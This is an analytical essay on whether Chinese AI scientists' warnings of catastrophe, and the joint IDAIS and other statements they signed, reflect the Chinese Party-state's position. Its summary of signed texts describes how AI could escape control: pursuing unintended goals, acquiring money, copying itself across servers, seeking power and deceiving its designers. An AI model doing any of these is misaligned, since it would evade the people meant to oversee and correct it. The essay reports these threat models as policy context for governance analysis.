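# Do Chinese Scientists' Warnings of AI Catastrophe Reflect the Party-State's Position?

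## The inference from scientists to the state

Since 2023 some of China's most eminent AI scientists and policy scholars have signed public warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting harm on the scale of a whole society, up to human extinction. Much of their worry concerns loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Foreign governments and researchers want to know whether China's leaders share these worries, because an international agreement on dangerous AI would be worth little without China. But the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (the Party-state) publish little about how they reach their views. The scientists, by contrast, speak at international conferences and write in English, and Western readers often take their words as evidence of what the Party-state thinks.

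Three signatories come up most often. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, served with Yao as a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned.

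Both supporters and critics of cooperation with China conflate such people with the state. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, lists warnings from Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences alongside speeches by President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. Fox News, reporting on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in late April 2026, called Xue and Zeng "Chinese AI governance officials". Both are academics on a committee of outside specialists that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology.

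Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. Eminent Chinese scientists warn in public that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. These scientists are close to power. They advise ministries and work at institutions that the state funds or supervises.
3. The Party-state limits what people may say in public, and people close to power have a lot to lose by crossing the limits.
4. So the leadership does not object to the warnings.
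5. So the leadership shares the warnings, or approves of them.

The Chinese state does limit what scholars can say. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor, and suspended her account after she warned about mass surveillance and a planned national online identity system. Her position at Tsinghua did not protect her, so the continued circulation of Yao's warnings is some evidence that the state does not object to them. It does not show that the state shares them, because a government can tolerate an opinion without adopting it.

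The argument also has a counterexample. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) describes Zhu Songchun, a Party adviser who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Zhu says developing AI is as important as the Mao-era push for long-range nuclear weapons. He is close to power, and nobody has silenced him. The same five steps would therefore show that the leadership shares his enthusiasm as well as Yao's dread. It may hold some of both, but closeness to power and the absence of censorship cannot show which view prevails.

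Evidence that a scientist influences the leadership can also be mistaken for evidence that the scientist speaks for it. A scientist who is still persuading the leadership of a view is expressing one that it has not yet adopted.

### What counts as an official position

An official position is a view that a body or person with the authority to do so states in the name of the Party or government. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, weighs Chinese texts on AI by asking who issued them, and one of his examples shows why the question matters. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance put out a set of ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan treated this as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the views of the leadership. In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative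 with nearly the same words in it, and Sheehan counted them from then on as a principle that the top leadership had endorsed. The wording had hardly changed. Extended to every kind of source, his reasoning gives an order from the most authoritative to the least:

| Source | Who stands behind it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions | The Party's senior leadership as a body | The "Third Plenum" decision of July 2024 |
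| Politburo readouts (official summaries of its meetings) and Xi's speeches | The small group that runs the Party, and its leader | The readout of an April 2025 study session; Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| State Council and ministry rules | The government, or one part of it | The 2023 measures on generative AI |
| Spokespeople | A ministry, answering the day's questions | Foreign ministry remarks of 14 September 2026 |
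| State media | Editors under Party supervision | A *Global Times* article of 16 September 2026 |
| Expert-committee papers | Outside specialists who advise a ministry | The 2021 ethical norms |
| Scholars speaking for themselves | The scholar | Yao's speeches and the joint statements |

The texts that bind the Party leadership are often vague about AI safety, while more specific texts are often not binding. The Third Plenum decision has a single clause on AI safety, and Sheehan could not tell from it which dangers the Central Committee had in mind. A later opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, was far more explicit about the control of large models, but its author was a provincial official.

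Ranking sources also helps when they conflict. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed the American debate about AI danger as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews. Two days later the *Global Times* printed Chinese experts' view that American calls for a slowdown were a way to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). But in July, in a speech quoted by MIRI, Xi had spoken of the need to "forestall loss of control", and his remark carries more weight because he outranks Guo. The two remarks are also compatible, since a government may fear a danger and still resent how a rival talks about it.

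Some bodies don't fit neatly into any of these rows. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of universities, laboratories and ministry research centres. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that it was a government office, though the state supervises every member. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has since confirmed that the government backs it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. This backing does not mean that the government has adopted the opinions of the association's members.

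*Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024) compares four documents that show how much the view of AI can depend on the source. A State Council readout and a vice minister's remarks presented AI as a source of economic growth. Researchers at an institute under the industry ministry discussed both applications and hazards, while two university authors wrote about American hegemony, manipulated public opinion, crime and mass unemployment. A reader who took the university authors' views for the government's would think the government much more pessimistic than the readout suggests. Creemers still finds such writing useful as a guide to possible policies, because experts close to the state habitually end with advice to regulators.

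### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It can refer to protecting a model from hackers, keeping politically sensitive material out of its answers, or preventing a disaster. Huey-Meei Chang raised the point about the word's double meaning in a statement to the US Senate that argued for keeping America's lead. Sheehan treats it mainly as a translation problem and writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

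In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville shows that *anquan* (safety or security) can refer to risks far removed from catastrophe. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards requiring developers to guard against 31 main *anquan* risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One of the drafting bodies helped write a set of sample questions that lists advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the companies that contributed to the standards had signed an AI *anquan* pledge in December 2024 that some Western analysts had welcomed as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk.

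Not every official use of *anquan* is a euphemism for censorship. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the Party used to mean mostly ideological and content security, but that some newer documents grouped AI *anquan* with large-scale industrial accidents, which is closer to the Western sense. A year later, Colville was still urging caution about this convergence. Both can be right, because the word may mean different things in a regulator's rulebook and a Party plan.

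*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so when an official promises AI *anquan* and a scientist calls for "AI safety", they appear to agree in English translation, whatever the official meant. An official text supports the scientists' warnings only where it names the catastrophic danger or lists AI *anquan* alongside other dangers of similar scale.

### Four readings of the warnings

On one reading, the scientists voice the official view. Chinese government officials took part in the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum where senior Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* called this a signal of "tacit official endorsement" for the forum and its outcomes. The Party need not dictate the statements for this reading to be right, because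 Tsinghua professors work under university leaders who are generally Party officials, they have a good idea of what the leadership wants, and they would be unlikely to keep signing for years against its wishes. Xi himself now talks of loss of control. Some in Beijing invite this reading too. A text on the website of CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, cites the scientists' part in international discussions to support the claim that China is open to dialogue on AI safety.

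Public disagreement among advisers counts against this inference. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024 where Yao called for urgent work on safety, Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, described AGI as a distant possibility. In 2024 Sheehan saw mounting evidence of shared concern, but he told Derek Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that safety advocates had long been drawn to the idea that AGI is close, while China's political leadership had not.

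In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren, a researcher who works from Chinese-language sources, thinks the scientists mostly speak their own minds within permitted bounds. Elmgren writes that prudent people keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent figures occasionally repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they believe it. But the bounds are fuzzy, and intellectuals have considerable leeway in their own fields where the top leadership has not settled on an opinion. What they choose to say is therefore some indication of what they think. On this account, what scientists say is more informative than their silence, since one who never mentions the danger may just be careful.

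Elmgren also allows that some experts may talk about AI risk out of vanity, to join a supposed global class of farsighted visionaries. He finds this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. Vanity is a poor explanation for Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, who was writing in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. His academy has nonetheless produced little safety research, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory under Zhou Bowen has produced a good deal. Elmgren rejects the idea that the warnings are a performance for foreigners. Most of the sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

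This argument applies less well to Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin than to the three scientists profiled in Elmgren's Logogram essay, because the joint statements had an international readership from the start. Other evidence supports the reading, though. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* points out that Western essays on AI safety remain freely accessible in China, a sign that the state has no coherent narrative of its own to enforce. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* documents academics and engineers who openly question the official enthusiasm for AI.

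*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, has a different emphasis. It describes Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their standing and connections to get an idea adopted as policy. Academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China, and these had both government ties and foreign colleagues. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the group worked to create a Chinese equivalent, and CnAISDA was the result. This account is compatible with the Logogram essay, which also carries Elmgren's name, because a person can sincerely hold a view and also promote it. But to the extent that the scientists were acting as policy entrepreneurs, their warnings were not the official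 position when they gave them, since people lobby for what they do not yet have. The study also places the group in a minority within Chinese AI policy.

Several American critics see the warnings as messaging aimed at foreign audiences. Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), wrote that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against American data centres through Sanders, who had given Xue and Zeng a platform. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* likewise describes Beijing as encouraging American movements to restrain American technology. Beijing would have a motive, since China gains if its rival slows down while Chinese companies press on.

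The Carnegie study offers better evidence for this reading, though it does not reach that conclusion itself. It found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad, that its website existed only in English, and that "safety" came before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. It also judged that the government backed the body largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Rosen's later evidence is weaker. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) ties the panel to covert Chinese accounts that OpenAI had caught posting about electricity prices and tariffs. OpenAI found no meaningful reach, and Rosen names no link between those accounts and either scholar. Xue used the panel to ask for "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).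 Guo's "fear-mongering" remark is also hard for the critics to explain, since a government trying to frighten Americans into a slowdown would have had reason to welcome their alarm.

### A test for the evidence

These readings overlap. Yao could believe the statements he signs, hope to move the leadership, and still be useful to diplomats who want China to look responsible. Most evidence will fit more than one reading, and it favours one only if it would be less likely under the others.

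Probability theory makes this exact. Take two possibilities, that China's leaders share the scientists' fear and that they merely tolerate its expression. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if leaders share the fear ÷ probability if they merely tolerate it)

Suppose, for illustration, that a public warning by a scientist such as Yao is 90% likely if the leaders share the fear and 60% likely if they only tolerate such warnings. The warning is then 1.5 times as likely if they share the fear, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that they share it from 50% to 60%. On these numbers, the warning is weak evidence of what the leaders believe.

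Additional warnings support the inference less than one might expect. Ten warnings of that strength would take even odds to about 58 to 1 if they were independent, but the same small group signs many of them. Whatever led the state to permit the first warning, whether shared fear or indifference, also leads it to permit the next. Once Yao had spoken without trouble in 2023, he was almost certain to speak again in 2024 in either case, so the likelihood ratio for the second warning falls towards 1.

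A text is stronger evidence that the leaders share the scientists' fear if leaders who merely tolerated the warnings would seldom issue it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a Central Committee decision naming loss of control had a 30% chance of appearing if the leaders shared the fear and a 5% chance if they did not. Its appearance would raise the odds that they share it from even to 6 to 1, although the decision was unlikely in both cases.

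The Chinese-language speeches that Elmgren collected are strong evidence against the view that the warnings are messaging aimed at foreigners, because such a campaign would be unlikely to begin with audiences in China. But the speeches do not show whether a scientist is speaking his own mind or voicing the official view, since he would have reason to address a Chinese audience in either case.

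## What the scientists have signed and said

Between March 2023 and April 2026, Chinese scientists and scholars put their names to at least ten international texts on the dangers of advanced AI. Some are open petitions of a sentence or a page, while others are detailed proposals that a few dozen people drafted together over several days. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin did not sign all the same texts, and the ones they signed often go well beyond a warning.

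### The petitions of 2023

The earliest of the ten is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi signed, and according to Logogram, so did Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI.

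Zeng and his colleagues then surveyed people in China about the letter. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the answers of 566 people who filled in an anonymous online questionnaire within two weeks of the letter's publication. A third supported a six-month pause in some form, 31% opposed it, and 30% thought it would have no effect. But 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance to cover every large model that serves the public. Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% still supported such a framework. A questionnaire like this can't measure national opinion, but it does show that Chinese people who followed AI disagreed from the start about slowing it down.

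In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua signed it. Neither Yao nor Xue is among the signatories the Center displays. The statement was easy to sign because it commits nobody to any particular measure. That July, Zeng spoke at the United Nations Security Council of a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The *Global Times*, a Party-controlled newspaper, printed his speech.

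### A programme for governments

In October 2023, Yao and Xue signed a much more demanding paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It had 25 authors, four of them at Chinese universities: Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

The paper explains how people might lose control of AI. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own. Training rewards capture developers' intentions only imperfectly, so a system may learn goals that nobody wanted. A capable enough system could then win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers to escape interference. People might also give control away, because a company or army that keeps slow human checks could lose to a rival that lets machines decide. The paper concludes that unchecked progress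 could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

The paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on regulators to give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced models from the start of development, and to make developers prove that their plans kept the risks within acceptable limits. For exceptionally capable systems, it recommended that governments be ready to license development, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

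### The dialogues, from Oxford to London

Also in October 2023, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, and the immediate shutdown of any system that did, along with all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

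The Oxford participants left the red lines undefined. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting that March, lists five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must be unable to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The same limit covers building new systems that are at least about as capable.
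- **Power-seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Help with weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
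- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Most of these limits apply to what a system can do, even if it never does it, so someone would have to test for the ability in advance. The signatories wanted developers to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would stay within these limits. They repeated the call for a third of research budgets and addressed it to government funders as well as companies. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether its regulations passed an international audit, which for China would mean letting outsiders judge its laws.

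In Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents and prepare contingency plans together. Before releasing any model above a set threshold, developers would have to make a high-confidence case that it was safe. The participants also wanted research into ways for states to verify safety claims, including each other's. Futurism found the statement strong on remedies but relatively vague about the dangers.

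The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about deception. Its signatories said that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they called for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that countries could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and systems that are safe by design.

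In April 2026 the group met in London and changed its emphasis. Zhang Ya-Qin's institute at Tsinghua posted the full text in both languages as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026). Most of it concerns terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer networks or design pathogens. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments to agree on legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, and to make DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The text mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead, and omits the earlier call for a third of research budgets.

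The London demands are milder than the earlier ones, although the danger had grown. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is close to what the Beijing statement had proposed forbidding. In Oxford the remedy for a crossed red line was immediate shutdown, whereas in London it was testing, delay and identity checks on users. This change makes the London text weaker evidence of what the Chinese leadership thinks. Almost any government fears terrorists with better weapons, so leaders who did not fear AI itself could still accept most of the text.

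### The call for a ban, and who signed what

The most radical demand came from outside the dialogues. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such systems can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's newsletter names Yao among the signatories, along with Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Ya-Qin. A ban goes much further than Xi's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control".

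A separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks governments for an international agreement on what AI must never do. Its individual signatories include Huang; Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu; and Liang Zheng, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue directs.

| Text | Date | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Extinction sentence | May 2023 | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan |
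| *Managing extreme AI risks* | October 2023 | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Qiqi |
| IDAIS Oxford | October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| IDAIS Beijing | March 2024 | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng |
| IDAIS Venice | September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie |
| IDAIS Shanghai | July 2025 | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi, Wei Kai |
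| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Huang Tiejun, Tang Jie, Zhan Xianyuan, Liang Zheng |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng |
| IDAIS London | April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

Yao signed all five IDAIS statements. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that he and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the most recent one. Xue is not listed as a signatory of the Oxford statement. Zhang Ya-Qin helped convene the Venice meeting, but the organisers' lists disagree about whether he signed its statement. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, though two of his researchers are. An absence may only mean that someone was busy that week, so these gaps are not good evidence that anyone changed their mind.

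The Shanghai list also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Wei directs its AI institute. Both work closer to the government than most university professors do, but they signed as individuals, like everyone else on the list. The ministry could have adopted the statement in its own name if it had wanted to.

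### Speeches and papers in China

According to Sheehan, Yao began to raise AI safety in public talks around 2020 and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he and Zhou both argued that AI research urgently needed to shift towards safety. It was Zhou's first public appearance as head of the Shanghai laboratory. In June 2025, in remarks MIRI quotes from the *South China Morning Post*, Yao warned that once large models are intelligent enough "they will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. A month later he signed the Shanghai statement on the same danger.

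Gao Wen, Huang and five other researchers had made a similar case in a 2021 paper on technical countermeasures to the risks of AGI. They described how an AGI might improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human intelligence. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They traced the danger to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people can't control. Their remedies included a better understanding of AI systems, methods for aligning and controlling them, and common standards for design and training.

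The paper's details are muddled. In Logogram, Elmgren points out that it uses "consciousness" in one place for a useful ability to learn quickly and in another for a machine's tendency to evade control. It also recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give machines human values. A paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and suggests that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work. To Elmgren the paper reads like a ramble of related thoughts. This makes it a poor research plan, but also unlikely to be official messaging, since a text the authorities had dictated would probably have been tidier.

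Zhou proposes a rule of thumb, the "AI-45° Law", that AI safety and capability should advance together, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Elmgren doubts that all the safety research at Zhou's laboratory is accurately labelled. Zhou describes one project, SafeWork, as a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but its main model was trained in much the same way as other large models.

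Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped found the field of AI in China, has worried more about existing machines. In a 2022 speech at a conference in Wuzhen, he said that people had already lost control of rudimentary machines, though they had expected this to happen only when robots became about as intelligent as humans. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness. He has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology. RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements.

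### Where they disagree

These scientists disagree most about when AGI will arrive. Gao Wen's remark at the 2024 conference that AGI was distant is consistent with his 2021 paper, because a catastrophe can be both likely by default and a long way off. The remark does weaken the case for drastic action now. Huang's forecasts have stayed close to 2045 for a decade.

They also differ about whether to slow down. Huang signed the pause letter and has never disowned it. In a 2025 interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime. But in the same interview he argued for stronger defences over slower progress, saying that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. Elsewhere he has called for investing as much in handling the risks as in development, though he doubted this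 would happen. Yao, by contrast, has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The scientists even disagree about which dangers are real. In 2022 Zhang Bo dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. Two years later, the Beijing signatories made such misuse one of their five red lines. Zhang has also argued that truly intelligent machines need some freedom and can't be completely obedient. If he is right, the full human control that the Oxford signatories wanted would make machines somewhat less intelligent. Huang's view is more hopeful than any of the joint statements. In 2015 he looked forward to humanity merging into the evolution of a "superbrain", though he said it might turn out to be a devil instead of an angel.

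### What this evidence can show

A signature on a joint statement is a rough guide to the signer's views. Dozens of people negotiate the text, and some will sign because they agree with its general direction. Huang's spear and shield remark is better evidence of his views than his signature on the pause letter, because he chose the words himself.

The Chinese-language speeches that Elmgren collected are evidence against the idea that the warnings are a show for foreigners. Yao's 2024 speech is weaker evidence, since the World AI Conference attracts an international audience. But the Chinese versions of the statements he signed also count against that idea, because nobody toned them down. The English text from Oxford says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese text says it "will" (*jiang*, 将). The English text from London says that trillions of dollars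 and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese text says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences are probably translators' mistakes, but both make the threat to human life sound worse to Chinese readers.

The scientists have disagreed in public about when AGI will arrive and whether to slow down, which also makes it unlikely that the Party told them what to say. Huang was writing about the subject in 2015 and Gao's paper came out in 2021, both before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Those dates make it less likely that the Party laid down even the general idea that advanced AI is dangerous and countries should cooperate. Zhang Ya-Qin has described influence in the other direction, saying after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when they drew up policy.

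None of this shows whether the leaders agree. Yao's urgency and Gao Wen's doubts conflict, so neither man's views are a reliable guide to the leadership's.

A sceptic could object that this variety exists only within limits set by the state, and that scientists talk about runaway machines because the topic is safe and avoid topics that are not. The objection is right about what is missing. In the Chinese-language remarks that Sheehan and Elmgren describe, nobody discusses how the Chinese state uses AI, the subject over which Lao Dongyan lost her social media account. The closest any of the three best-known signatories comes is in Bengio and colleagues, an English-language paper that lists "pervasive surveillance" among possible harms but accuses no country of it. So the public record probably exaggerates how much Chinese experts worry about loss of control compared with abuses by the state.

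But the limits can't explain why Yao warns of extinction, because they also allow Gao's doubts, Zhu Songchun's enthusiasm and silence. When several opinions are equally safe, a scientist's choice among them is likely to be his own.

Scientists can safely discuss the topic, but this shows only that the leaders tolerate it, perhaps because nobody in Beijing today can be blamed for a disaster that future machines might cause. Some of the demands are less comfortable, since an international audit of Chinese regulation or a ban on superintelligence would constrain the state directly. Yao signed the call for a ban in October 2025, and the following June Tsinghua was publicising his signature on the London statement. The authorities may be very tolerant of such demands, or they may not expect anyone to act on them.

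## What the scientists' advisory roles show

People who treat the scientists as voices of the state usually point to their titles. China's leading AI experts hold many titles, and these differ greatly in what they allow their holders to do:

| Kind of post | Examples | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public office | Fu Ying, vice foreign minister until 2013 | State the government's position and act for it |
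| Seat on a formal advisory body | Xue, counsellor of the State Council and chair of the science ministry's AI governance committee; Zeng Yi, member of that committee | Send officials advice, which they may ignore |
| Informal or occasional advising | Gao Wen's lecture to the Politburo in 2018 | Persuade, with no standing right to be heard |
| Honour | Yao's Turing Award and his letter from Xi | Enjoy more prestige |

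Only someone who holds public office can have the authority to speak for the state. The three best-known signatories, Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, do not owe their reputations to public office.

### Six careers

Yao is the most honoured of these scientists but has few official posts. He won the Turing Award in 2000 and left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the university's newer College of AI. The institute's undergraduate "Yao Class" has supplied talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Singer and colleagues profile him at some length but list no government advisory seat. They do mention a public letter of June 2024 in which Xi praised his scientific work.

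Yao had signed the Oxford and Beijing statements by the time of the letter, so his warnings had not lost him Xi's goodwill. The next month he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The letter is good evidence that the leadership tolerates Yao's warnings, but it does little to show that the leadership agrees with them, because Xi had good reason to praise a Turing Award winner who had moved from Princeton to Beijing, whatever Xi thought about extinction.

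Xue has the best claim to be a government adviser. His profile at Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college he heads, lists him as a counsellor of the State Council (*guowuyuan canshi*). The premier appoints these counsellors to study policy questions and send recommendations to the government, but they can't issue orders. Xue also chairs the expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry set up in 2019.

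Some of Xue's other titles sound grander than they are. He co-convenes an appraisal group under the State Council, but it deals with academic degrees in public administration. CISS's *XUE Lan* also lists a seat on a national committee for "strategic consultation and comprehensive review". He is a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution in Washington and an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon, and he has served on a United Nations committee of experts on public administration. The Brookings fellowship doesn't show that he speaks for Washington. The comparison with his Chinese roles isn't exact, because the Chinese state could end his career and Brookings could not, but an adviser's seat in either country means much the same thing, that somebody wants to hear what he thinks.

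Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Besides his seat on Xue's committee, he served on the UN's advisory body on AI and on the expert panel for the international AI safety report, to which governments nominated members. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Singer and colleagues describe as something like an AI safety institute for Beijing. He told *TIME* that he is "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees", a remark that Fox News quotes under the wrong name. Zeng's claim to influence policy does not necessarily mean that he agrees with what the government finally decides.

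Zhang Ya-Qin made his career in business, holding senior posts at Microsoft and serving as president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019, before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. There is no good public evidence that he holds an advisory post with the Chinese government. He did advise on the international safety report, but that was a British project. China doesn't publish every advisory appointment, so he may well have one. But anyone who cites him as a government adviser should be able to name the body he advises.

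Gao Wen is a computer scientist at Peking University and directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen. He gave a lecture to the Politburo, which suggests he is closer to the leadership than most of the signatories.

Fu Ying is the only one of the six who has been a senior official. She was a vice foreign minister from 2010 to 2013 and now heads CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua. While in office she could state China's position. Since then she has written as a private person with unusually good connections, and it can be hard to tell which parts of her writing have official backing. Her February 2025 article in the *South China Morning Post*, which introduced CnAISDA to foreign readers, reads like an official announcement. In it she also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open-source models, accepting that they might be easier to misuse but arguing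 that their transparency made problems easier to find. Experts were divided on this question, but her position was convenient for China, whose companies are among the leading developers of such models.

### How advice reaches officials

Scientists advise the government most visibly through expert committees. A ministry appoints specialists to draft principles or norms, then decides what to do with the drafts. It can publish a draft in the committee's name and see how people react before committing itself, as the science ministry did with the ethical norms of 2021. Experts also help write technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a system in which developers must register and test their models, and specialists from industry, universities and government write the accompanying standards. This gives the specialists real influence over how companies test a model, but less say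 over which dangers the regulators want tests for.

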